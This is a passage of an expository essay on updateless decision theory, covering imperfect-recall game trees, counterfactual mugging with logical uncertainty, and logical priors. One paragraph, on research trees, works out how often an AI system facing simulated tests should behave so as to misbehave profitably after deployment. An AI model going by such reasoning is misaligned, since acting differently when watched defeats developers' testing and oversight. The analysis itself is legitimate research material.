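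Piccione and Rubinstein call the example a paradox because the driver seems to have a reason to abandon the plan once on the road. Under the best plan, the driver always reaches the first intersection and reaches the second two times out of three. A driver who arrives at an intersection can therefore assign a probability of 1/(1 + 2/3), or 0.6, to its being the first. If the driver now picks a new p for this intersection and any later one, the best choice is 1/3, which seems to be worth 1.8, compared with 1.6 for keeping to the plan. Yet a driver who uses 1/3 from the start gets only 1 on average.

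Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, reply that the considerations in the bar and on the road do differ, but that they don't conflict if the driver on the road can change only the present decision and expects to follow the plan at the other intersection. Exiting is then worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing is worth 2 at the first intersection and 1 at the second, so its average value is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6, and the driver gains nothing by departing from the plan. The question doesn't arise in Slepnev's model, because the player compares whole strategies from the root and never needs the probability of being at a particular node in an information set.

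Gilboa (1997), in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, objects to the tree itself and argues that modellers can and should draw such problems so that no information set contains two nodes on one path. Redrawing the tree can also change the best payoff available to the driver. Suppose that one intersection has a red sign and the other a blue one, in random order. Each colour gets its own information set, and no path visits either set twice. The driver can now plan to exit at red and continue at blue, which leads home half the time and has an expected payoff of 2. To restore the original optimum of 4/3, the modeller has to add a rule that the driver acts the same way at both colours.

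### Independent random choices

The driver's best plan requires a new random choice at each intersection. Scott Garrabrant, commenting on Slepnev's post, noticed that Slepnev had assumed this without saying so. Game theorists call a plan that allows a separate random choice at each decision a behavioural strategy. In a mixed strategy, the player instead randomises once, before play starts, over complete plans. A driver who tosses a coin in the bar and obeys it at every intersection either exits at the first one or ends up at the motel, and never gets home. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that, with only one player, a behavioural strategy can be better than every deterministic plan only if the player is absentminded. With perfect recall, the two ways of randomising are equivalent.

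Slepnev added the assumption to the post. Garrabrant replied that whether an agent can randomise in this way is an empirical question, and described two identical copies of a person in identical situations. Each must choose A or B, and they win if their choices differ. If each copy independently chooses A with probability p, they win with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half. If both run the same deterministic calculation, they always make the same choice and lose.

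Slepnev thought it reasonable to let the driver toss a coin at each intersection. Garrabrant accepted this for the driver but not for every agent. If Omega simulates a deterministic program and puts a dollar in the one of two boxes it will not pick, the program cannot get the dollar without an outside source of randomness. They settled on treating a randomising agent as a deterministic agent with a free coin. The modeller can draw the coin as an extra option that leads to a chance node. Slepnev kept the original assumption because the driver's puzzle is the only one in the post that needs it.

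Garrabrant's objection matters more when the unknown fact is the agent's own output. A behavioural strategy treats the predictor's run and the real run as separate draws, which is correct only if each run has its own source of randomness. If the predictor also copies the program's random numbers, the chance of getting the dollar falls from one half back to zero. This does not affect the tree for Newcomb's problem, because the best strategy there does not randomise.

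### Fallenstein's worlds and policies

Fallenstein's *SUDT* gives the same answers without a tree. The modeller lists the possible worlds and their prior probabilities, the situations in which the agent might have to act, and the actions available in each. For each world w and policy π, the modeller specifies an outcome o(w, π), and a utility function u gives that outcome a value. The agent chooses the policy that maximises

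Σ P(w) × u(o(w, π)).

The outcome depends on the whole policy, so a predictor needs no decision node. If an action in one situation affects what a predictor does in another world, the modeller includes that effect in the outcome function.

In a comment on Fallenstein's post, Slepnev pointed out that the model seems to put every coin toss before every action, and asked what happens if Omega tosses a coin only after a certain choice. This question led him to the game tree. The two models can still represent the same problems, because a world can specify in advance how every coin would land. For the driver, suppose somebody rolls a three-sided die at each intersection. There are nine equally likely worlds, one for each pair of rolls, and the driver's situation is the number on the current die. If the policy is to exit on a 1, the driver takes the first exit in three worlds, gets home in two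 and reaches the motel in four. The average is (2 × 4 + 4 × 1)/9, which is 4/3 again.

Fallenstein also solves a puzzle from a user called Psy-Kosh in which a million people sit in separate rooms. Omega tosses a coin with a 1 in 1,000 chance of heads. On heads, Omega asks all of them to name the result; on tails, it asks one person at random. The group succeeds if everyone who is asked answers correctly. Anyone who is asked can infer that the odds are about 1,000 to 1 in favour of heads, because on tails Omega would probably have asked somebody else. But if everyone therefore answers "heads", the group succeeds only when the coin lands heads, or 0.1% of the time. If k ≥ 1 people would answer "tails", the group succeeds with probability 0.999 × k/1,000,000, which is 99.9% when all million would. Slepnev gets the same answer by placing everyone's decisions one after another in a single tree,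 all made by one player who forgets between rooms.

### How hard the trees are to solve

Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo showed in 1992 that a computer can find the best strategy in time polynomial in the size of the tree if the player has perfect recall. The result does not hold if the player forgets.

Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan (2020), in *A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization and Games with Imperfect Recall*, explain the difficulty by showing how to turn any polynomial into a tree. For the driver's formula, 4p − 3p², a chance node picks one of the two terms with equal probability. If it picks 4p, the player makes one decision and gets 8 for continuing. If it picks −3p², the player makes two decisions and gets −6 for continuing both times. Exiting at any point gives 0, and all three decisions belong to one information set. The expected value is ½ × 8p − ½ × 6p², or 4p − 3p², the same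 as in the highway problem, although the tree has a very different structure.

A general method for solving these trees would therefore find the maximum of any polynomial when each variable lies between 0 and 1. Gimbert and colleagues show that deciding whether a forgetful player can reach a given payoff is NP-complete, even without absentmindedness. A proposed strategy is easy to check, but nobody knows an efficient way to find one. With absentmindedness, the problem is as hard as deciding whether a set of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers, which most researchers believe is harder. Tewolde and colleagues prove that the problem remains NP-hard even for trees three moves deep with only one information set.

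Finding a strategy that is merely close to the best is also NP-complete, according to Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024) in *Imperfect-Recall Games*. It is easier to find a strategy that passes the test in the driver example, which requires that the player cannot gain by changing a single decision and keeping to the strategy elsewhere. A computer can find such a strategy to moderate precision in polynomial time, but that strategy may be far from the best.

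*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests several methods for finding the best strategy on 61 trees. Gurobi, a commercial program that guarantees the best answer if it finishes, finished on only 28% of them and never on trees with more than about 100,000 nodes. Methods that improve a strategy step by step handled trees with up to 23 million nodes. They found the best strategy in every listed case where Gurobi finished, but on one random tree with 42,000 nodes their best strategy was worth 0.65, while Gurobi found one worth 0.69 before its time ran out. The paper also constructs a tree on which all the step-by-step methods end up arbitrarily far below the best value.

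Some of their trees describe a developer who tests an AI system in simulation before deploying it. The simulated and real decisions share an information set, as in the tree for Newcomb's problem. In one example, the system gets a payoff of 10 for misbehaving after deployment, 1 for behaving, and 0 if it misbehaves in a test. If there is always exactly one test and the system behaves with probability p, its expected payoff is p(10 − 9p), which is highest at p = 5/9. With two tests, the best p rises to 20/27, and with nine or more tests, the system does best by always behaving.

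The puzzles that interested Slepnev have only a few nodes, so a modeller can solve them by hand. But the best strategy in any tree follows mathematically from the tree, so it is also a logical fact, and in the model the player already knows it. A player facing a tree with millions of nodes could be as unsure of the best strategy as Savage's bettor is of a digit of pi.

### Counterfactual mugging with an ordinary coin

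*Counterfactual Mugging* (Vladimir Nesov, 2009) describes an encounter with Omega, an honest and highly reliable predictor. Omega has tossed a fair coin, which landed tails, and asks the agent for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000, but only if it had predicted that the agent would hand over the $100 on tails. Omega will never return, and paying brings no benefit in the actual world.

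The tree starts with the coin toss. On tails, the agent decides whether to pay. On heads, Omega simulates an agent who hears the request, and the simulated agent makes the same decision. The two decision nodes share an information set, although no path goes through both. A strategy of paying with probability p is worth

0.5 × $10,000p − 0.5 × $100p = $4,950p.

The best strategy is to always pay, which earns $4,950 on average, while refusing earns $0. An agent who first updates on seeing tails compares losing $100 with losing nothing, and refuses.

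Slepnev noted that some people dislike giving Omega's simulation a decision node, because it raises confusing questions about what counts as an observation. A commenter on Fallenstein's post objected to the utilities instead. If the agent cares only about the branch it is in, the $10,000 on heads is worth nothing to it, and paying loses $50 on average. Fallenstein answered that the agent's values are part of the problem and not something a decision theory should settle. He also doubted that changing the utilities could stand in for updating in general. When the choice determines whether the agent exists, the modeller has to assign a utility to outcomes without the agent, and ordinary updating has no equivalent of that utility.

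The answer also depends on which branches the modeller includes. One of Nesov's readers proposed No-mega, a second predictor who gives $10,000 to people who would refuse Omega. If the agent meets No-mega with probability r and Omega otherwise, a policy of paying is worth $4,950(1 − r) and a policy of refusing $10,000r, so refusing is better once r exceeds about 33%. Other readers replied that the story gives a reason to believe in Omega but not in No-mega. That is a good reason to leave out the extra branch, but the modeller has to supply it before drawing the tree.

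### A digit of pi in place of the coin

Now suppose Omega uses a distant digit of pi. If the digit is even, Omega pays $10,000 to an agent that it predicts would have paid. If the digit is odd, Omega asks for the $100. The agent does not know the digit but could work it out with a long calculation.

The commenter lackofcheese used the same tree as for the ordinary coin, gave each parity a probability of one half and added a third action, "calculate". His solution was to pay whenever Omega asks, including after a calculation. He thought only the kind of prior differed from the original problem, and said it was hard to justify any split other than 50/50. The exact split matters much less here than giving the false branch some weight at all. If the even branch has weight q, paying is worth $10,000q − $100(1 − q), which is positive whenever q is above 1/101, or about 1%.

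With an ordinary coin, the branch that did not happen is still logically consistent, but if the digit is in fact odd, the even branch contradicts arithmetic. A calculation on that branch could prove that the digit is odd, which contradicts the assumption that it is even. In standard logic, anything follows from a contradiction, including both "paying earns $10,000" and "paying earns nothing", so Slepnev's question about what a second calculation would show there has no obvious answer. Halpern and Pass could include impossible states in their model because nobody in those states derived anything further, whereas the "calculate" action makes the agent derive more.

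The modeller still has to draw something after "calculate", and the best plan depends on what it is.

| What a calculation shows on the even branch | What it shows on the odd branch | Best plan after calculating | Value before the cost of calculating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd | Odd | Pay | $4,950 |
| Even | Odd | Pay on seeing "even", refuse on seeing "odd" | $5,000 |
| A contradiction | Odd | Pay on finding a contradiction, refuse on seeing "odd" | $5,000 |

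If the calculation gives "odd" on both branches, the agent doesn't learn which branch it is on, and the two nodes stay in one information set. If the results differ, the nodes belong to separate sets. The simulated agent can then pay, which earns $10,000, while the real agent refuses and keeps the $100. The calculation reverses the real agent's choice but adds only $50 in expected value, so it is worth doing only if it costs less than that.

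lackofcheese's reply to Slepnev supports the first row. Only one of the two worlds is real, he argued, and any real calculation takes place there. The other branch is a scenario that Omega constructs by altering the logical facts that a simulated agent sees. The agent cannot tell whether its input is real or altered, so calculating does not help, and it should pay in both cases. He conceded that this assumes Omega's alteration is a coherent operation.

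He then suggested that the agent could find out by running a theorem prover in isolation and having it connect the digit to as many other mathematical facts as possible. If the prover reached a contradiction, the agent would conclude that Omega had altered its world, and pay. Otherwise it would refuse. This is the third row of the table. Whether it would work depends on how thoroughly Omega can alter the facts, which the tree does not specify.

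With an ordinary coin, physics determines what happens on each branch, and the modeller only has to record it. With the digit, lackofcheese had to decide for himself how much weight to give the false branch, what a calculation on that branch shows, and which nodes the agent can tell apart. He had to make similar decisions in his tree for Agent Simulates Predictor. After that, he could find the best strategy with a line of arithmetic, but he acknowledged that only a further theory could justify the decisions. Slepnev advised defining the logical prior precisely, and expected that the problem would then look more like programs or logical formulas than like a diagram.

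## A fixed prior over theories that may be inconsistent

lackofcheese's advice was to pay Omega $100 even after calculating the digit of pi and finding that it is odd. Before the calculation, the payment looks like the losing side of a good bet. Afterwards, the agent can prove that Omega was never going to give it $10,000. Slepnev and Wei Dai had argued over this case in 2012, and a year later the argument led Slepnev to a model in which the agent never changes the weights it gives to mathematical theories, even those it has since proved false.

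### Writing a successor

In Slepnev's *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012), an AI has to write a program, P, that will face the mugging in its place. The AI can't compute the digit yet, but P will have as much computing power as it needs. Any money P wins or loses is the AI's. Slepnev argues for paying as follows.

1. A good decision theory does whatever it would have committed itself to do in advance.
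2. Committing in advance is equivalent to writing a successor and leaving the decision to it.
3. When the AI writes P, it does not know whether the digit is even or odd.
4. P can only pay or refuse when Omega asks, so writing P amounts to choosing one bit.
5. Choosing "pay" is the same as accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is even and loses $100 if it is odd.
6. An AI that gives each parity a probability of one half values this bet at $4,950 and accepts it. P should therefore pay, and by the first step the AI should also pay if it faces Omega itself, whatever it has computed by then.

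If the argument is right, the AI needs a fixed set of weights over logical possibilities, some of which may be inconsistent. Slepnev called this a logical prior. The weights record how much the AI's creators cared about each possibility when they could not tell which one was real. Slepnev found this startling because the AI would keep paying even when the digit seemed as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4.

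In the discussion under Wei Dai's *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (2012), the post that had prompted the argument, Nesov objected to the fourth step. He argued that P doesn't have to follow a blanket rule, because it can compute the digit and act on the result. A commenter called Tyrrell answered that Omega asks for money only if the digit is odd, so P can already infer the parity from the request and has nothing further to condition on. Slepnev at first thought that Nesov's point had refuted his argument, but then took this back.

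The first two steps also need support, since what an AI wants its successor to do may differ from what it should do itself. In 2024, Demski still knew of no theorem showing that updateless agents would choose to remain updateless. The following year, Demski and colleagues sketched some basic results of this kind for agents that maximise expected utility. One of Demski's readers had suggested why such results might fail in general. When a person programs an AI to do something, their choice probably resembles those of other people, whereas an AI that makes the same choice a thousand years later, with vastly more computing power, probably resembles other advanced AIs. Demski accepted that the proof would have to assume there is no such difference, and that this is a big assumption. The assumption matters little in the mugging, though, because Omega's forecast depends only on whether P pays,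 not on how P came to do so.

### Paperclips and staples

Wei Dai's own problem has two agents. One wants as many paperclips as possible, and the other as many staples. Omega has calculated the millionth digit of pi, built a universe that depends on the result, and put one of the agents in charge. The agent in charge can make either paperclips or staples.

| Millionth digit of pi | Agent in control | Paperclips it could make | Staples it could make |
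|---|---|---|---|
| Odd (the actual case) | Paperclip maximiser | 10^10 | 10^20 |
| Even | Staple maximiser | 10^20 | 10^10 |

The paperclip maximiser confirms that the digit is odd. The staple maximiser then asks it to hand over control, arguing that both would have agreed to swap before they knew the digit. At that point, the paperclip maximiser could expect half of 10^10 paperclips without a swap and half of 10^20 with one, and the staple maximiser would gain just as much from swapping.

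Wei Dai doubted both possible answers. If the staple maximiser is right, an agent should honour deals it would have made in ignorance of facts it now knows. He asked how far this goes, and what deal the agent would have made if it had not known that 1 + 1 = 2. If the staple maximiser is wrong, it seems that the two should not have agreed to swap even before they knew the digit.

He also had a practical case in mind, in which two people building an AI together have to settle how much weight it gives to each person's goals. They could fix the weights now, without knowing how capable the AI will be or how efficiently it could serve each goal. Or they could let the AI work out a fair bargain later, when it knows more. If they wait, the facts may put one of them in a much stronger position, as the digit did for the paperclip maximiser.

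### Does a proof remove a world?

Nesov had introduced the digit-of-pi version of the mugging in *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009). He wanted to undermine the intuition that a coin could have landed either way but a logical truth could not have been different, though by 2012 he was arguing for the opposing view.

He explained that in updateless decision theory, an agent has a fixed collection of possible worlds and learns from observations only where it is in that collection. An agent that sees a coin land tails learns that it is on the tails branch, but the heads branch stays in the collection and keeps its value. By calculating, however, an agent can learn that a world was never in the collection. Once it has proved that the digit is odd, the even branch "doesn't exist and has zero value", so paying just costs it $100. By the same reasoning, the paperclip maximiser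 should keep control.

Wei Dai asked what the paperclip maximiser would do if Omega described the set-up before anyone could compute the digit and offered it a chance to rewrite itself. It would presumably rewrite itself to hand over control, since this raises the expected number of paperclips. A theory that recommends keeping control would then also recommend that the agent switch to a different theory when offered this chance.

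Nesov also noticed that learning the digit leaves the two agents worse off on average, whichever way it turns out. While neither knows the digit, an agreement to swap gives each of them half of 10^20. Once both know it, the one in control keeps 10^10 and the other gets nothing, which averages half of 10^10. A person who decides alone can't lose from free information, because they can always ignore it. The two agents lose because each one's willingness to swap depends on whether the other will ignore what it learns. Nesov changed his mind more than once and finally said that he no longer knew what the correct decision was.

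His distinction between finding one's place and finding out what exists therefore didn't settle the dispute, but it does show what an agent with a logical prior has to deny. Such an agent treats a proof the way it treats seeing how a coin landed, as evidence about which branch it is on.

### What would have happened if the digit were odd

A commenter, jacobt, thought the problem had no answer because Slepnev had not defined it. Suppose the digit is even. Omega then has to work out whether the agent would have paid if the digit had been odd and the agent had checked. But an agent that checks will find that the digit is even, so there seems to be no fact about what it would have done after verifying that it was odd.

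In a 2009 post, Nesov proposed one way to supply such a fact. Omega takes the agent's program, finds the routine that computes the digit, replaces its result with the opposite parity, and runs the rest. This never produces a contradiction, because the altered program is an ordinary program that contains a wrong value. Wei Dai replied that the result depends on how Omega performs the operation, and that there is "no objective answer" to what an agent would do if 1 were even. But there is an objective answer to what the agent would do if someone told it that the digit was odd, since Omega can run the program on that input.

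An example of the difficulty from the same discussion is the question of what 13 × 3 would be if 3 × 3 were 8. A person who multiplies column by column gets 38. A computer that multiplies in binary may never use the fact that 3 × 3 is 9, so the change has no obvious effect on its answer. Nesov accepted that more pervasive facts are harder to isolate. A distant digit of pi enters the agent's reasoning through one routine, whereas the fact that 1 is odd affects almost everything.

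In the 2012 discussion, another participant suggested comparing the lengths of proofs. If the digit is even, then "if the digit is odd, the agent pays" and "if the digit is odd, the agent refuses" are both true, because a false premise implies anything, but their shortest proofs may differ greatly in length. For an agent that always pays, a few lines about its program are enough to prove the first statement, while a proof of the second has to show that the digit is even. Omega would use the shorter proof and predict that the agent pays.

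Somebody objected that this unfairly penalises an agent when the digit has a very short proof, since the agent may be unable to shorten the proof that it pays. One answer was that a logical fact works as a coin only if it is harder to settle than simple facts about the agent.

### Three ways to build the prior

Slepnev took the problem to a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studied the theory of AI. His *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) describes three constructions, most of them by Slepnev and the researcher Paul Christiano. Each assigns weights to theories, where a theory is a set of axioms together with everything that follows from them.

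Researchers already knew how to spread probability over consistent theories. Demski's *Logical Prior Probability* (2012) builds a theory by choosing sentences at random and discarding any that contradict earlier ones. The probability of a statement is the chance that it eventually appears in the theory. Christiano and Fallenstein had a similar method that goes through all possible axioms and, whenever the theory so far doesn't decide an axiom, adds either the axiom or its negation at random.

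These methods can't represent ignorance about a digit of pi, because the axioms of arithmetic already settle it. No computer can carry out Demski's procedure exactly, because no general method can tell whether a set of sentences is consistent. His approximation searches for contradictions for a limited time, and the limit rises with each new sample. At any moment, some of the theories it accepts contain contradictions it hasn't found yet. Demski needed those theories to disappear in the long run, while Slepnev wanted to keep them.

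Slepnev and Christiano first tried to weaken the consistency test by letting a theory pass if it had no short proof of a contradiction. They went on adding axioms as before. But a theory can pass this test when neither of its possible extensions does. Suppose that "short" means at most 100 lines, that adding an axiom A to a theory leads to a contradiction in 80 lines, and that adding the negation of A leads to one in 90. Combining the two derivations gives a proof of about 170 lines that the original theory contradicts itself. That is over the limit, so the theory passes, but the process cannot add either A or its negation. Slepnev considered adjusting the earlier probabilities, but gave up the idea because he saw no way to guarantee that they would settle down instead of oscillating.

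Their next attempt started from complete theories, which take a position on every statement. A theory's quality is the probability that it satisfies a randomly chosen consistency requirement, so a consistent theory has quality 1. A statement's quality is the highest quality of any theory containing it. Slepnev could then define a counterfactual in which A implies B if "A and B" has the same quality as A alone. This means roughly that B holds in at least one of the theories containing A that come closest to being consistent.

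This definition allows contradictory conclusions from the same premise. If Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, is consistent, it can neither prove nor refute its own consistency. Adding either the statement that it is consistent or the negation of that statement therefore creates no contradiction, so both combinations have quality 1. By Slepnev's definition, Peano arithmetic would then imply both that it is consistent and that it is not. Omega would likewise conclude both that the agent pays and that the agent refuses whenever the two statements fitted equally well with the false digit.

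### Sampling proofs

The construction that Slepnev judged successful goes back to using proof lengths. Suppose a computer generates proofs at random, with longer proofs less likely, and throws out the invalid ones. Some of the remaining proofs lead from "the agent takes action a" to a statement about the agent's utility. The probability of utility u conditional on action a is the share of those proofs that conclude the utility is u.

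For example, suppose each extra symbol halves a proof's chance of turning up. If one proof derives a utility of 5 from an action in 10 symbols, and the only other relevant proof derives a utility of 0 in 14 symbols, the first is 16 times as likely. The action then leads to 5 with probability 16/17, or about 94%. For each action, the probabilities of the possible utilities add up to 1. In a consistent theory, the action the agent takes leads to its true result with probability 1. Spurious proofs, which rely on the fact that the agent does not take an action, usually have to include a simulation of the whole agent, so they are long and carry little weight.

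Slepnev noticed that this procedure doesn't require a consistent theory. For example, one could add the axiom "the billionth digit of pi is even" to Peano arithmetic. If the digit is odd, the new theory is inconsistent and proves everything, including every possible utility. But a proof that uses the contradiction must first establish that the digit is odd, which presumably takes a very long derivation. Short proofs therefore give the results we would expect if the axiom were true. The computer can sample proofs from several such theories, weight the theories, and add up the results.

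This is still not enough for a straight bet. If the agent gives equal weight to both parities and can choose only between "accept" and "decline", it will accept any bet that looks favourable under those weights, without calculating the digit. Slepnev therefore borrowed an idea from Wei Dai's proposed "UDT2", in which the agent chooses which program to run next instead of choosing its final answer. He called the result UDT1.5 because it might be wrong and he didn't want to use up a whole version number on it. UDT1.5 has three parts.

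- The modeller supplies a program U, which contains the agent and returns its utility, and theories T₁, T₂, … with weights w₁, w₂, ….
- The agent A looks for a program B that approximately maximises the expected value of U. It then runs B and returns B's answer. If A has received an observation, it passes this on to B.
- To evaluate B, the agent picks a theory at random according to the weights and samples a valid proof from it. P(U = u | A runs B) is the probability that the proof establishes "if A runs B, then U = u", given that it establishes some statement of the form "if A runs B, then U = …".

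### The mugging and the straight bet

Suppose the digit is even under one theory and odd under the other, and each theory has a weight of one half. In the mugging, Omega uses Nesov's method. If the digit is even, Omega runs the agent's program with the result of the digit routine changed to "odd", and pays $10,000 if the altered program hands over the $100. The straight bet wins $10,000 if the digit is even and loses $100 if it is odd, and involves no prediction.

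| Program B | Mugging: even theory | Mugging: odd theory | Mugging: average | Bet: even theory | Bet: odd theory | Bet: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree without computing | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Refuse without computing | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Compute, and agree only if the result is "even" | $0 | $0 | $0 | $10,000 | $0 | $5,000 |

The program that computes earns nothing in the mugging because Omega's altered copy finds "odd" and refuses. In the bet, it wins when the digit is even and avoids the loss when it is odd, so computing is worth up to $50. If computing costs less than that, UDT1.5 agrees to pay in the mugging but calculates the digit before accepting the bet, and Slepnev wanted both answers. The agent can predict what the third program will do without running it, because a short general proof that the routine is correct,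 combined with the added axiom, gives the result in each theory.

The answer to the mugging depends on how the modeller describes Omega. Suppose Omega runs the agent's program on the request for money without altering the routine. The third program then averages $5,000 before the cost of computing, as in the version of lackofcheese's tree where the calculation shows a different result on each branch. If that cost is low enough, UDT1.5 picks this program, and the agent refuses a real request. Slepnev claimed only that the algorithm solves the problem "given a suitable prior", but the solution also requires a suitable assumption about how Omega predicts the agent.

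The sampling rule causes a less obvious difficulty. Because the agent mixes the proofs from all the theories before it works out the shares, a theory loses influence if its relevant proof is longer. Suppose again that each extra symbol halves a proof's chance of being sampled. If the proof for "pay" in the even theory is seven symbols longer than the one in the odd theory, perhaps because it has to describe Omega's altered copy, the even theory's effective weight falls from 1/2 to 1/129. Paying is worthwhile only if that weight is above 1/101, so this small difference in length would make the agent refuse. The modeller can avoid this by working out the expected utility in each theory separately and then averaging with the original weights, as in the table above.

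The notes also leave open how the agent finds a good program B. An agent that compares many programs by sampling proofs must do a great deal of computing before it can decide whether to compute the digit. Halpern and Pass have the same gap in their model, which does not count the computation needed to compare machines.

### Where the weights come from

Slepnev chose the two equal weights by hand. Equal weights are the natural choice for the parity of a distant digit, but other logical facts are less symmetrical. Suppose Omega instead uses the first digit of an enormous power of 2, paying $130 if it is even and asking for $100 if it is odd. With equal weights, a policy of paying has an expected value of $15. But the leading digits of powers of 2 follow Benford's law, under which small digits are more common, and only about 39% of them are even. With those weights, the same policy loses about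 $10 on average. Two creators who don't know the digit would therefore build agents that behave differently if only one of them had heard of Benford's law.

The weights must also account for how Omega chose its question. One reader of Nesov's post worried that an Omega who knows pi could pick only digits that let it collect the money. Nesov answered that Omega isn't trying to win, and that its decision to play doesn't depend on the digit. An agent that is unsure about this can include in its prior a probability s that Omega picks its digits so that it always asks for money. A policy of paying is then worth $4,950(1 − s) − $100s, which is positive as long as s is below about 98%. A participant in the 2012 discussion would have paid, however obvious the digit, if he could verify that Omega had honestly tried to choose it at random, in effect treating the choice of digit as an ordinary coin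 toss.

The case of 2 + 2 = 4 is harder. In Slepnev's notes, the agent inherits its logical prior from creators who couldn't calculate certain things. Since the creators knew that 2 + 2 = 4, they would give no weight to a theory in which 2 + 2 = 5, and the agent would not make sacrifices for such a world. Even if the theory had some weight, the sampling method would handle it badly, because a contradiction follows from its axioms in only a few lines. Absurd proofs would be about as short as sensible ones, so the estimated utilities would mean very little.

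This gives a definite answer for an agent someone has built, but a person or an AI deciding what to do now has no obvious moment at which to fix its prior. One participant in the 2012 discussion thought that logical priors were very likely the right answer to "what kind of AI should I write?", and that Wei Dai was asking the much harder question of which decision theory he himself should follow.

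### Letting the prior change

The creators may also have been wrong or overlooked something. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) considers an agent that commits to a plan and later becomes aware of a possibility it had never thought of. The agent can revise its prior to include the new possibility and then judge the plan by the revised prior, but it does not update on its other observations.

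Demski argues for a broader version in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024). Suppose Omega returns every week and asks for another $100 because of the same coin toss. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have paid $10,000 every week in which it predicted payment on tails. An updateless agent values each payment at $4,950, so it pays forever. By the hundredth week it has given away $10,000 to benefit a world that it knows is not its own. Demski expects people to feel more uneasy if Omega uses a digit of pi. One reader said he would pay every time for the coin but leaned towards never paying for the digit. Others saw no problem with repeated payments, and Demski later agreed that the example persuades mainly people who already share his view.

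His other example is Lizard World. The agent begins with a 50% probability that it will find itself in a world of lizards, who reward it if its policy is to update in the ordinary way everywhere else. If the reward is worth more than $4,950, the agent refuses Omega's request on Earth to please lizards it now knows it will never meet. An agent that updates would stop considering the lizards once it saw that it was on Earth. Demski argues that an agent needs a broad prior to learn, and that a broad prior will contain many such odd worlds. A reader pointed out that there may be just as many worlds that reward the opposite behaviour. Demski admitted that he had overstated the problem, but thought the effects of these worlds were unlikely to cancel out completely.

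He describes a possible remedy called Eventual Learning. The agent still chooses a policy using earlier beliefs, but the date of those beliefs moves forward without limit. For instance, it might decide each week using what it believed a year before. It would then pay Omega for about a year after a coin toss and stop. Under the same rule, the answer to the question about 2 + 2 would change over time, because an agent would count as ignorant only of what it had not worked out a year earlier.

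Slepnev's successor argument applies to this agent too. While it is still uncertain, it wants its later self to keep paying, so it has a reason to remove the rule that moves the date. Demski replies that this incentive exists only for an agent that trusts its prior, and that an agent with a broad prior can see that the prior contains a lot of nonsense. He does not propose Eventual Learning as a requirement of rationality.

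### Bargaining between possibilities

Demski also suggests that the possible worlds could bargain over a policy instead of having fixed weights. Suppose that the agent has $500 and Omega will come five times. To maximise average wealth, the agent should pay every time. But if both sides get nothing when they fail to agree, John Nash's standard bargaining rule recommends maximising the product of the agent's final wealth on the two branches. The agent should then pay twice.

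| Times the agent pays | Wealth if Omega rewards it | Wealth if Omega asks it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The result assumes that both branches get nothing without a deal. In the story, the branch that Omega asks for money can refuse and keep its $500, so it has no reason to accept a deal in which it only pays. Demski acknowledges this and imagines that the payments are part of a larger bargain. His *Geometric UDT* (2025) makes the proposal more explicit. The modeller divides the prior into hypotheses, takes ordinary updating as the fallback policy, and maximises the product of each hypothesis's gain over it. If the two parities of the digit are separate hypotheses and the mugging is the only thing at stake, the odd hypothesis can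 only lose, so the agent does not pay.

Slepnev questioned whether an updateless agent needs any of this to learn. In the discussion of *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, he described two envelopes. Opening one gains $100, opening the other loses $10,000, and a long computation reveals which is which. An updateless agent with enough time will run the computation and open the right envelope. Without enough time, it will open neither, since a random choice loses $4,950 on average. UDT1.5 handles this case the same way as the straight bet on pi.

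Demski answered with the example of an agent that is unsure whether it values puppies or rainbows and will later find out. A universe full of rainbows is worth 100 if rainbows are what matters, and a universe full of puppies is worth 90 if puppies are. Waiting for the evidence and then making whichever one matters is worth 95 on average, compared with 50 for always making rainbows, so the agent learns as Slepnev expects.

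Now suppose that each set of values also covers the other world, so that someone who values rainbows wants them even in the world where puppies are what matters. If the agent always makes rainbows, the rainbow hypothesis assigns a value of 100 in each world, and the average rises to 100. Following the evidence is still worth 95, so the agent ignores the evidence and makes rainbows everywhere. Demski calls such hypotheses nosy neighbours. Slepnev doubted that they made sense. Demski replied that they are mathematically possible and hard to exclude, because one world can contain computations that simulate another, and a hypothesis can assign value to the results. This matters for a prior over mathematical theories because those theories contain statements about computations.

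### A prior that the problem does not supply

Demski's *Coherent Care* (2026) distinguishes two things that philosophers often call a decision problem. A decision-point consists of the agent's present beliefs and available actions. A full decision problem is a procedure that takes a method of deciding, consults it at one or more decision-points, and produces an outcome. At the decision-point where the agent knows that the coin landed tails, refusing Omega looks best. But over many runs of the full problem, methods that pay do better on average, and Demski takes this as an argument for updateless choice.

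The comparison is fair only if the beliefs that the problem gives the agent match what happens when the problem runs. Demski calls such a problem calibrated. Updateless decision theory finds the best policy for any calibrated problem of the type he defines, but it needs a prior, which the problem does not supply. An agent that updates needs only the beliefs it has at the time. Demski considers the need for a prior a real drawback of the updateless approach. One unsettled question he raises is which mathematical truths the prior should already include.

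A probability of one half is calibrated for a coin because the coin can land differently each time someone runs the problem, but a particular digit of pi is the same in every run. If that digit is odd, an agent that pays loses $100 every time, and its prior of one half for "even" doesn't match the actual frequency, which is zero. The modeller can make the prior calibrated by drawing the digit's position at random, as Nesov suggested in 2009, but then the agent is uncertain about which digit Omega picked, and its prior no longer has to give weight to a false theory.

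## Agents that choose by searching for proofs

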